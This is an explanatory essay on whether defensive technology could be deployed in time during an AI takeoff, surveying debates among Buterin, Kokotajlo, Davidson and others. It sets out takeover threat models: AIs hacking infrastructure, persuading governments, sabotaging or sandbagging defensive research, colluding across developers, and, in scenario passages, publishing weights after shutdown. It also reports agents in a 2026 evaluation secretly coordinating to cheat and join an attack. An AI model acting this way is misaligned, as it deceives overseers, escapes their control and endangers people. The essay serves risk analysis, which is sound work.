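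Proofs about cryptography also rely on assumptions that nobody has proved. One project has shown that an eavesdropper on Signal, the messaging app, can't distinguish an encryption key from random data, provided a certain mathematical problem is hard. If an AI found an easy solution to that problem, the proof would still be correct but would no longer guarantee security. In September, Buterin called the chance of a break in Bitcoin's hash functions or its proof-of-work system "tiny". The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December suggest that some widely used cryptography is less secure than people assumed, though not necessarily the kind Bitcoin relies on.

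Replacing broken cryptography is partly a social problem. Buterin expected Bitcoin to handle at least the threats its users can address without consensus, such as a flaw in one of the programs that connect to the network. Changing Bitcoin's rules requires agreement among people who don't answer to any central authority. Decentralization makes it hard for an attacker to take over all the defenses at once, but it can also make them slow to replace.

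## Could defenses be built in time during a software-only intelligence explosion?

If takeoff lasted only a few months, defenders could repair a lot of software. They could not refit many buildings or replace much hardware in that time, so most physical defenses would help only if people had installed them beforehand. An attacker would also need physical equipment for some kinds of takeover, though not for hacking or persuasion.

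A software-only intelligence explosion is a difficult case for d/acc because AI improves while the number of factories, robots and electricians stays about the same. In Chan and colleagues' central estimate, software efficiency would double nine times in 17 months, an increase of about 500-fold. A school district might wait that long for a contractor to start installing new ventilation.

Better AI would shorten part of the wait, since it could design the system in minutes and fill in the permit application. But if a project takes 100 weeks, 20 of them for design and paperwork, an AI that did those instantly would still leave 80 weeks of manufacturing, official approval and installation.

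### How long each defense takes

Software repairs are the fastest defense. A browser maker can update most of its users within days, but repairs that each organization has to install itself take longer. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and that about 8% were still open after a year.

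Replacing a cryptographic standard takes far longer. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), from NIST, the US agency that sets these standards, estimates that computer systems can take 10 to 20 years to fully adopt a new one. A single company in a hurry can be much quicker, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own cryptography in less than seven months.

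Labor is likely to limit how quickly air filtration can be installed. The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, according to its Energy Information Administration, and roughly 400,000 people install and repair heating and air-conditioning systems there. If two workers needed a week to fit filters and germ-killing lamps in an average building, the whole workforce, working on nothing else, could finish in about 30 weeks. A tenth of the workforce would need almost six years. Neither estimate includes homes or the time needed to manufacture the equipment.

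Simple products can arrive sooner. The OECD reported that China raised mask production from about 20 million a day to more than 100 million within weeks in early 2020. Portable air filters are harder to make than masks, but people can plug them in themselves.

Verified hardware, meaning chips and devices that their owners can check for hidden flaws, is probably the slowest defense to build. Buterin points to IRIS, an early project for inspecting chips, and expects manufacturers will eventually have to design production lines around verification. He gives no timetable. For comparison, the chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. Manufacturers could save time by adapting existing factories, but the new chips would still have to replace those in power stations, hospitals and phones.

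The table shows what defenders could finish if they started on the first day of takeoff and AI did not speed up the work.

| Defense | Time to deploy | 3-month takeoff | 12-month takeoff | 10-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic software updates | Days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs that each owner installs | 55 days for half, a year for 92% | More than half | Most | Yes |
| New cryptography at one AI company | Under 7 months | Some critical systems | Yes | Yes |
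| New cryptography everywhere | 10–20 years | No | No | Just in time at best |
| Masks and portable filters | Months | Some | Many | Yes |
| Filters and lamps in US commercial buildings | 7 months to 6 years | Few | Only as a national emergency | Yes |
| Verified hardware | 4 years or more | No | No | In the most important systems |

An early start matters a great deal. A defense that takes four years to deploy would be ready by the end of a one-year takeoff if people began work three years before takeoff. This is a good argument for starting slow defenses first, even though fast ones produce results sooner.

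Partial defenses also help more in some fields than in others. Air filters in half of a city's buildings would slow an epidemic, but securing half of the computers on a hospital's network may achieve little if an attacker can enter through the other half.

### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

Recent events in cryptography show that AI can find a weakness much faster than people can remove it. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement of December 5 that they had found weaknesses in some internet cryptography "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organizations have to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, instead of correcting a mistake in one program.

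Three US agencies said on December 2 that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI also said there was no immediate threat to the public. But the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

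A genuine weakness can still be impractical to exploit. If breaking a key would take a trillion years, an attack that is a thousand times faster still takes a billion. Neither the companies nor the governments have named the algorithms or said how much easier the discoveries make an attack. Two days before the companies' statement, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to switch quickly.

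Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. The US government's existing deadlines are much later. An executive order from June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish, though their most important systems must use post-quantum methods for encryption keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. NIST (2026) now urges organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and the National Security Agency (NSA) wants operators of the most sensitive government networks to accelerate immediately.

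The slow part is replacing the old cryptography everywhere it is used. Moody and colleagues describe several layers that have to change, including the rules computers use to communicate, shared software libraries, security hardware, and the systems that issue digital certificates. An application often can't switch until the layers beneath it have. Post-quantum algorithms also tend to use larger keys, so manufacturers may have to redesign some hardware. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

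Past replacements were slow too. Moving away from SHA-1, an older method for checking that data is unaltered, took years, and in some cases more than a decade, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Cybersecurity Center Outlines Roadmap for Secure Migration* (2025).

AI could speed up the next replacement by finding old cryptography in an organization's code, rewriting it and testing the result. Suppose a replacement takes ten years, with eight years of software work followed by two years of replacing equipment. If AI did the software work a hundred times as fast, the total would fall to about two years and one month, which is still too slow for a one-year takeoff.

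Parts of the internet can already change quickly, partly because a few companies control the major browsers and can update them remotely. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that post-quantum encryption protected most of the human traffic it handled, little more than a year after NIST published the first standards. That figure doesn't cover digital signatures, which are being replaced more slowly, or the many machines that aren't used to browse the web.

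Defenders were also lucky. NIST had asked cryptographers for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 because it was worried about quantum computers, so tested replacements were ready when AI found a different way to attack the old methods. Defenders may not have replacements ready next time. Mowshowitz responded to the news by warning that AI will gain capabilities people had not considered in advance.

The replacement standards might also need replacing. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against lattice cryptography, the basis of two of NIST's first three post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the research has no practical consequences for today's systems but lowers its long-term confidence in some of these methods. NIST is still confident in its standards. If AI found a practical attack on them, organizations might have to start a second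 replacement before finishing the first.

This is a reason to build systems whose cryptographic algorithms can be replaced without redesigning everything else. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability, called crypto-agility, as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. Crypto-agility would help against attacks nobody has thought of yet, and work on it can begin long before takeoff.

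Finally, the people who found these weaknesses told the government and kept their methods secret. A misaligned AI that made the same discovery would probably tell no one. Defenders would then start work only after noticing an attack, and they could not undo the exposure of secrets the AI had already read. Even successfully replacing the encryption would protect only future messages. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

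### Is six months too far behind?

Attackers face delays as well. In July 2025, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagreed about how much this helps defenders. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose even if their AI was aligned, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. Davidson replied that a six-month lag "seems fine" because rolling out physical infrastructure would take years, as would an AI takeover.

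Davidson's reply is least convincing for hacking. An AI can break into other computers from the chips it already runs on, and six months is a long time for an attacker to see flaws that defenders can't. Many systems are easy targets even for weaker AI. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and blames cheap technology for leaving old weaknesses in place. A misaligned superintelligence could use the same weaknesses, though the warning isn't about one.

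However, controlling the world's computers wouldn't give an AI lasting control of the world, because computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people provide most of these. If people discovered the intrusion, they could disconnect machines, though this would be very disruptive. The danger is greater if an AI can hack drones and automated factories that humans have already built, because it then wouldn't have to spend years building its own. Davidson's delay therefore becomes shorter as people connect more robots and weapons to networks.

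Persuasion needs even less equipment. An AI that convinces governments to trust it can have humans build the infrastructure for it. The construction may take years and happen in full view, but people who think the AI is on their side won't use that time to prepare a defense. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) suggests that superhuman persuasion is the easiest way for AI to reach a point where humans can no longer stop it, and that this might happen before AI has spread widely or become fully superintelligent.

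Kokotajlo thinks defenses against persuasion would also come too late. He challenged Buterin to describe in a scenario who would build the AI advisers meant to protect decision-makers, and when. He argued that in *AI 2027*, nobody could build them until 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

A biological attack needs a laboratory and materials but not a large factory, because a virus copies itself inside the people it infects. Defenders have to manufacture equipment and install it in millions of buildings, so in this case the physical delays fall mostly on them, which is the opposite of what Davidson's reply depends on.

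But an AI that killed everyone before robots could run power stations and chip factories would soon lose the machines it runs on, so to survive it would have to wait. This is the best argument for Davidson's view, since the wait could give defenders years to install filters.

The argument doesn't cover an AI that uses a plague as blackmail, or one that keeps enough people alive to work for it.

Davidson's reply is most convincing for open war, because an AI can't conquer the world with robots that don't exist yet. Kokotajlo answered that by then the AI might control the output of the two largest economies. Even if France's power grid resisted every hack, he wrote, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

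A takeover might therefore begin with fast steps and end with slow ones. For example, an AI might secretly enter the world's main computer networks in its second month but need three years to build enough robots. Defenders would have almost three years to respond if they noticed the intrusion immediately, but almost none if they noticed only when the robots were ready.

### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

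Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how long this slow stage would last in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that build more robot factories could then double in number about once a year with current physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

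The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024. Reaching a billion would take almost eight doublings, or nearly eight years if the number doubled every year. Most of today's robots are arms fixed to a factory floor, so 4.7 million is a generous starting point. But an AI might need far fewer than a billion to keep its own power stations and chip factories running.

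If two sides start with equal numbers of factories and robots, and these double every year, a six-month lead gives one side only 1.41 times as many as the other. If they double every two weeks, the same lead gives it about 8,000 times as many. Davidson's reply is reasonable when doubling takes a year but hopeless when it takes two weeks.

Faster construction would also help defenders, which is why Buterin expects the second-strongest AI to be able to install defenses in our buildings. But defenders have harder work to do, because a robot factory can go up on empty land, while filters have to go into occupied buildings with many different owners. Defenders also need factories of their own.

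In a very short takeoff, neither attackers nor defenders get much new equipment. If the number of robots doubles every year, it grows by only 19% in three months. An attacker moving that quickly would have to rely on hacking, persuasion, disease and existing machines, and Davidson's delays help least against these methods.

### What if AI spreads slowly?

Alexander expects AI to improve faster than society adopts it. His median estimate is that once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years, but will take ten years to actually do half of those jobs. In most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading.

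He bases the ten years partly on personal computers, which took about 20 years to reach most workplaces after becoming invaluable for most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, and it could do much of the installation itself. He expects delay mainly because of regulation, though he notes that it has held back Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

The more important date for defenders is when humans lose any plausible chance of stopping a hostile AI. Astral Codex Ten estimates a 50% chance that this happens within ten years of human-level AI, and a 25% chance that it happens within three. Ten years would be enough for most of the defenses in the table, while three would be enough for software repairs and an urgent ventilation program but not for replacing cryptography everywhere.

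In the future he considers most typical, human-level AI arrives in 2031 and superintelligence in the late 2030s. The US government's 2035 deadline for new cryptography would then probably be early enough. If takeoff instead took one year, superintelligence would arrive in 2032, three years before the deadline.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast people and institutions change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI especially cautiously where mistakes are dangerous, so they doubt that it will quickly gain control over important parts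 of the world.

They recommend resilience, meaning policies that would limit damage and help society recover no matter how AI develops. Many of these policies, such as stronger computer security and wider access to AI for defenders, overlap with d/acc. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure.

If they are right about the pace, resilience has time to work. Slow adoption would also leave a misaligned AI with fewer automated factories and weapons to seize. But slow adoption also delays defense. A hospital has to buy, approve and install an AI security system before it is protected. An AI inside a laboratory can attack the hospital even if the hospital uses no AI.

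## What happens if one developer or one coalition of AIs gets far ahead?

If a misaligned AI gets far enough ahead of everyone else, clean air and secure software might save people from its first attack but probably wouldn't stop it from winning. Several competing AIs would not help either if they joined forces against humans. The danger depends on how a technical lead turns into power and whether AIs from different companies behave as rivals.

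### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might dictate the future. A project could do so if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarizes his argument that such a project could use its advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

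Bostrom observed that leading projects in some past technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of their closest followers. Takeoff speed largely determines whether a lead of that size is decisive. *Superintelligence 6* explains that his "fast" takeoff lasts minutes to days and his "moderate" one months or years. If a developer with a three-month lead went through takeoff in three days, it would have superintelligence for almost three months while its closest follower still had roughly human-level AI. Even a follower that had begun its own takeoff might be far weaker when the leader finished.

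A lead also lasts longer if ideas spread slowly, and if governments don't regulate the winner or seize its gains. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage, partly because humans are wary of large risks. A commenter on Grace's summary gave the example of the United States when only it had nuclear weapons. The country probably would not have accepted even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI that cared about the resources of whole galaxies might.

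Grace published her summary alongside a reply by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a secret technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group can usually gain more by selling the technology than by hiding it. Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, and considered such a jump unlikely. By the same calculation, a company that spends $100 billion a year would need to become about 100 times as productive.

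*Critique of Superintelligence* raises the related objection, in *Part 2*, that Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage depends mainly on takeoff lasting only days or hours, which would leave existing institutions no time to intervene. On that reading, a slower takeoff would remove most of the danger.

An AI could be extremely dangerous even without a decisive advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a ruler may also have to withstand every future attack. Defenders who prevent an AI from taking over may therefore still have to stop it from causing a global catastrophe.

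### Can a slow takeoff produce one?

Christiano expected AI to change the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this forecast and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of it would take between four months and three years, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

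Kokotajlo's critics had said that no project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He replied that the leader wouldn't have to, because every project can use public discoveries but only the leader can use its own secrets, so it has more to work with than any single rival. He thought an AI company could live on investors' money for years while keeping those secrets. Britain had failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks more than one company does. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

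Developers who fall behind might respond by pooling their research. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than organizing a trade embargo, because progress in AI depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded could itself come to dominate everyone else.

By early 2021, Kokotajlo had decided that the argument was wrong. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If public research then speeds up so that the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. That lead still equals three years of progress at the old pace, but Kokotajlo's historical comparison required 30 years of progress at that pace.

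This correction favors d/acc, but only if most progress comes from research that everyone can use. Kokotajlo still thought that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A software-only intelligence explosion inside one secretive company could easily give it that share. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research, so secrets would be easier to keep than in earlier periods of rapid progress.

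### From capability to control

A company with the world's best AI does not automatically control the world. Several other things have to happen:

1. **The AI's copies must work toward one goal.** Grace points out that all copies of an AI together could be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners would be using them for different purposes.
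2. **The AI must gain power outside its computers.** It needs factories and weapons, or people who will use theirs on its behalf.
3. **Governments must fail to stop it.** Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it take the world's resources.
4. **All this must happen before rivals catch up or combine.**

An AI could get past governments and gain physical power at the same time by winning over one powerful government. Christiano had agreed that a major nation might pull ahead and win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he had imagined AIs taking over the company that built them, and the company then taking over the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some crime, rather than by fighting the US Army.

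He compared this with the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro defeated empires of millions with a few hundred men. Other commenters under Grace's summary objected that the Spaniards had help from local rebels and disease. Kokotajlo thought this made the comparison better, because an AI could have human allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with one following the AI's advice.

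### How *AI 2027* removes the rivals

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* relies on a second-strongest AI that can help defend humanity. The scenario still has several candidates in August 2027. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, has 20% of the world's compute. American companies together have 70%, and China's DeepCent has 10% and is two months behind.

AI 2027 says little about what happens to OpenBrain's American rivals in the ending where everyone dies. The White House draws up a plan to seize trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of computing power to 50%, but this ending never shows the government using the plan. In the other ending, the American projects merge. Kokotajlo told Buterin that he imagines the leading AIs absorbing their competitors, forming partnerships with them or driving them out of business during 2028. He may be right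 that this is likely, but the story assumes it without working out the business and politics involved.

OpenBrain's AI then wins over the government. Researchers at the company find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, largely because they fear losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 persuades officials by ordinary means. It gives them excellent advice, trades favors and supplies evidence that it is safe, which many of them already believe. Within months, most senior officials rely on it.

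China's AI remains a strong rival, but it is misaligned too. It recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two systems want different things but agree to support each other against humans. Each convinces its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both governments let their AIs build robot factories and armies. In 2029, the AIs propose peace, and both countries replace their systems with Consensus-1, a new AI that "has no rival". It is supposed to serve everyone but in fact serves the two AIs that designed it.

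In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is only two or three months behind OpenBrain during the critical period in late 2027, so humanity would have needed a capable rival whose AI was on humanity's side, not just rivals "somewhat keeping up".

The outcome in *AI 2027* also depends heavily on human choices. The committee would have tied if one member had voted differently. China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, and the American president refuses because the United States is winning. The scenario therefore shows how a world with several strong developers could become unipolar, but it doesn't show that technology alone would cause this.

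### Defending against a larger army

Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's three preconditions, which include local control of security, could prevent a sudden strike that kills nearly everyone, but he expected Consensus-1's robot army to win the war that followed. By the end of 2028, the factories in *AI 2027* are making a million robots a month. Five months of that output would exceed the world's 2024 total of 4.7 million industrial robots, though only some of the new robots would be weapons.

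Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, looked for a version of local control that could deal with this. He thought American police forces running different AIs would probably lose to a national military run by a single AI. But the government might buy AI from several companies and run different military units on different systems, so that no single AI could command the whole army.

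Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could use several AI suppliers, but he expected that it wouldn't, because doing so would slow it down in the arms race with China. Officials in the scenario also already believe that OpenBrain's AI is safe, and the AI is extremely good at persuading them to keep believing it. Their trust and the AI's persuasiveness would be less of a problem if the government required several suppliers years earlier, before any AI was good enough to lobby against the rule. The disadvantage of moving more slowly than China would remain.

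### The cost of being careful

Rivals also have to stay close in capability while at least one of them does the work needed to make its AI safe. Kokotajlo expected the resulting delay, often called the alignment tax, to last more than three months.

Suppose two companies are equally advanced and one of them spends four extra months on safety. The careful company's AI would then be half as capable as the other's if capability doubles every four months, and a sixteenth as capable if it doubles every month. Safer AIs would therefore tend to fall behind more dangerous ones, even if all the companies started out equal.

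*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story from Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, explores this in a closer race. In it, OpenBrain has two American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, which start 2027 only one month behind. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their AIs reason in a form that people can't read, which makes the AIs much more capable. Elaris tries this method but finds that it hides bad behavior, so it keeps its AI's reasoning readable. Elaris falls further behind, even though it has more compute than OpenBrain.

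In this story, safety research takes little compute. OpenBrain spends 3% of its compute on safety, and NeuroMorph raises its share to 9% after its AI causes four deaths in a hospital. A company that spends 9% instead of 3% has only about 6% less compute for everything else. Elaris makes a far larger sacrifice by not using a powerful method until it knows how to use it safely.

A careful company loses less time when companies share what they learn. Elaris eventually uses NeuroMorph's research on reading an AI's internal activity, and can then adopt the faster kind of reasoning without the misbehavior. Developers could reduce the delay by publishing their safety methods while keeping their other advances secret. Nobody knows whether the remaining delay would be closer to three weeks or three years.

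### Defenses designed by the leader's AI

In a fast takeoff, people would probably ask the best available AI to design their defenses. Demski objected that in *AI 2027* this AI is the attacker. All the best AIs belong to one coalition, and if a defensive technology would hinder them, they could either fail to invent it or produce a version that doesn't work.

A commenter gave the example of an AI that invents a deadly virus with an unusual property, then designs an air filter that stops every virus except that one. People would install the filter themselves, and it would pass every test that used ordinary viruses.

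Davidson thought sabotage would be risky for the AI because OpenBrain's employees don't want to die and so have a reason to check for it. He suggested that they ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be evidence that it was holding back. The company could then train it to stop, perhaps removing some of the misalignment as well. Davidson doubted that a real company would go to so much trouble, and he wasn't sure how much it would help.

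His test works only for ideas that humans can have. Suppose human experts could think of 10 of the 50 best projects. The AI would have to include those 10, but it could leave out any of the other 40 without failing the test. Filters, masks and germ-killing lamps would make the list because people already know about them, but a defense that only a superintelligence could invent might never appear.

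Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone would act on the evidence, and he compared the AI to OpenAI. Many people worry that a few AI executives could gain enormous unaccountable power, and outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would prevent it. He thought OpenAI was quite possibly doing none of them, yet most people do not conclude that it is evil. A misaligned AI could similarly voice loud support for many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Some employees would become suspicious but would struggle to convince the others.

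Finnveden found the comparison misleading. OpenAI would probably change its behavior if the US government and most of civil society demanded it, and a company has even more power over an AI it runs on its own computers. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrusted the AI and wanted strong defenses, but he had been imagining one with leaders who trusted the AI and a few worried employees.

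*AI 2027* supports both sides. Agent-4 does only some of its safety research badly, and the humans are warned when an older AI that monitors it discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings makes it better at certain safety tasks, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to fail at them. This supports Davidson's point that sabotage can leave traces. But the committee finds the evidence inconclusive and votes to continue.

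Defenses that people can test for themselves are safer to accept from an AI they don't trust. An engineer can measure how many particles a filter removes, and independent laboratories can repeat the test with different particles. Nobody has an equally simple test for an AI adviser that is supposed to reveal when another AI is lying.

### Would misaligned AIs side with each other?

Several misaligned superintelligences might keep one another in check, at least for a while. Finnveden thought they would be more likely to coordinate, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. They would probably find a way to communicate, even if their developers tried to keep them apart.

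Davidson asked why an AI would conspire with other AIs when it could partner with humans. A single AI that revealed the conspiracy to humans could expose all the others, and humans can reward it for doing so. Humans also have courts and contracts, which many of them are committed to upholding. An AI that joins a conspiracy has to rely on partners who are already lying and breaking the law. Davidson compared such a conspiracy to a revolution whose members turn on each other after they win.

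The size of the necessary reward depends on what the AI wants. Suppose three AIs have a 60% chance of overthrowing humanity together and would share the winnings equally. Each can expect 20% of the world's future resources. An AI that values each additional unit of resources equally would want at least 20% from humans if it was sure of getting it, or 40% if it thought the chance was only 50%. Another AI might be able to do nearly everything it cares about with 1%, so it would accept 1% from humans if it was more than 60% sure of getting it.

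Finnveden supported offering deals to AIs but doubted that the deals would reliably prevent a takeover. He saw a less than 50% chance that humans would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would save them. Davidson replied that an AI with modest desires needs much less, and that a few people could make the offer without asking all of humanity. Finnveden allowed that such an AI might be happy with "a big bitcoin wallet", but answered that a few people can't give an AI legal rights that others are unlikely to take away.

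Thane Ruthenis was more pessimistic. He argued that ordinary humans can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they can neither check whether it will keep its side nor punish it for breaking its word. He argued that it would help them against the other AIs, then betray them once they were no longer useful.

AIs may also have better ways to enforce promises than humans do. Finnveden expected them to make sure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to carry out their agreement, and then gradually replace themselves with it. If one side cheated when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight Consensus-1 in 30% of its own computers as well as everything the other side had. Two superintelligences might be able to check that a new AI will honor their bargain, but humans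 could not safely make the same kind of agreement until they learned to check an AI's goals.

Davidson eventually agreed that superintelligent AIs would become competent enough to make useful deals, whereas humans might not. Finnveden thought that once AIs passed some level of intelligence, humans probably couldn't tell which one to believe, because each could give arguments too complicated for them to judge. Davidson hoped for simpler evidence, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself to outside computers.

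Deals therefore look more useful early in takeoff than late. An AI only somewhat smarter than humans still depends on human institutions, and people have a better chance of understanding the evidence it gives them. Once an AI controls its own factories and army, it could take most of what a contract would offer it.

### How different are AIs from different companies?

Even AIs that don't conspire may fail in the same way. Demski argued that hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies might not be enough for Buterin's strategy, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. He added that text written by one AI can end up in another's training data and make the second act like the first. Distillation would strengthen this effect.

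Suppose each of five companies has a 20% chance of making its superintelligence safe. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. If all five use the same method and it either works for everyone or for no one, the chance is 20%, the same as with a single company. For real companies, the chance would be somewhere in between.

Independence also increases the chance that at least one AI is dangerous. In the same example, five independent companies would almost certainly produce at least one misaligned superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's story about a closer race draws attention to both effects. A safe AI has some advantages in the resulting contest, because humans will help it if they recognize that it is safe, and it doesn't have to keep up a lie about itself. But a misaligned AI can break laws, act without permission, and concentrate on whichever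 kind of attack is hardest to defend against.

Similar AIs may also find it easier to conspire. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of warning humans about a plot, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. If all ten think alike and make the same decision, the chance is 10%. Davidson's hope that one AI will inform on the others is therefore much more realistic if developers build their AIs in different ways.

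There is already evidence that copies of closely related models can coordinate without permission. METR and Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents behaved during the July 2026 evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined the attack. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group.

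Those agents were trying to do well on a test, not to take over the world, and the investigators found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had reported no known cases of agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Still, the incident shows that running AIs in separate environments does not make them independent. The agents could act together without a plan agreed in advance because they had similar goals and a way to communicate.

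All the agents came from OpenAI. Most were copies of an unreleased model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether models from different developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would cooperate in the same situation. Those models would have less in common, but they might gain just as much from cooperating.

At least one agent refused to take part after judging that another agent's actions were malicious, according to a passage a reader quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong. This mildly supports Davidson's argument, though one refusal among 1,200 agents did not stop the attack. To protect humans, a dissenting AI must also warn them in time and be believed.

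### Kokotajlo's challenge

Kokotajlo asked Buterin to test his ideas by writing his own version of *AI 2027*. He suggested one page on defensive work that people could begin immediately, one on where events start to differ from the original, and up to three on what happens until about 2035. The story would have to show how misaligned AIs fail to take over despite winning the trust of political and business leaders, or why those leaders never trust them. Kokotajlo similarly asked Davidson for five pages on how deals between humans and AIs could lead to victory.

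Writing out a scenario is a demanding test of a strategy because, unlike a list of defenses, a scenario has to explain who builds each defense and whether it is ready in time. But a scenario can also make a strategy look worse than it is. Defenses that moderately reduce many different risks may be valuable even if no single story shows them preventing a catastrophe. Kokotajlo has applied this method, which Lawfare calls "scenario scrutiny" in a 2026 interview about *AI 2040*, to his own proposals. *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, describes the United States and China becoming very open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

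One LessWrong reader wrote a d/acc version of *AI 2027*. In it, robots and military drones kill people in 2028, American lawmakers restrict AI, and a pandemic later pushes the United States and China into a pause. The rescue comes mostly from early accidents and the political reaction to them, so the story hardly tests whether defensive technology works. A misaligned AI planning a takeover would also have good reason to avoid such accidents.

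The AI Futures Project's *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a story about a closer race, is a better test of whether rivals help, although it isn't a d/acc scenario. By the end of November 2027, the story's three American companies have almost merged into one. NeuroMorph joins Elaris voluntarily, and the government then forces OpenBrain to sell Elaris most of its compute. This time, the merger helps, because Elaris has the only AI that turns out to be safe.

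Decentralization, by contrast, helps the misaligned AI. When the American government shuts down Agent-4, the AI publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of countries that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept, each thinking it has gained independence, but they are all running the same hostile AI, which gains access to their weapons.

Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, because the safe AI has far more compute and is improving quickly. They instead offer a deal in which humans and the safe AI keep the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the two misaligned AIs take the other three-quarters. Kokotajlo found this sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

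## How have proponents answered the charge that there is too little time?

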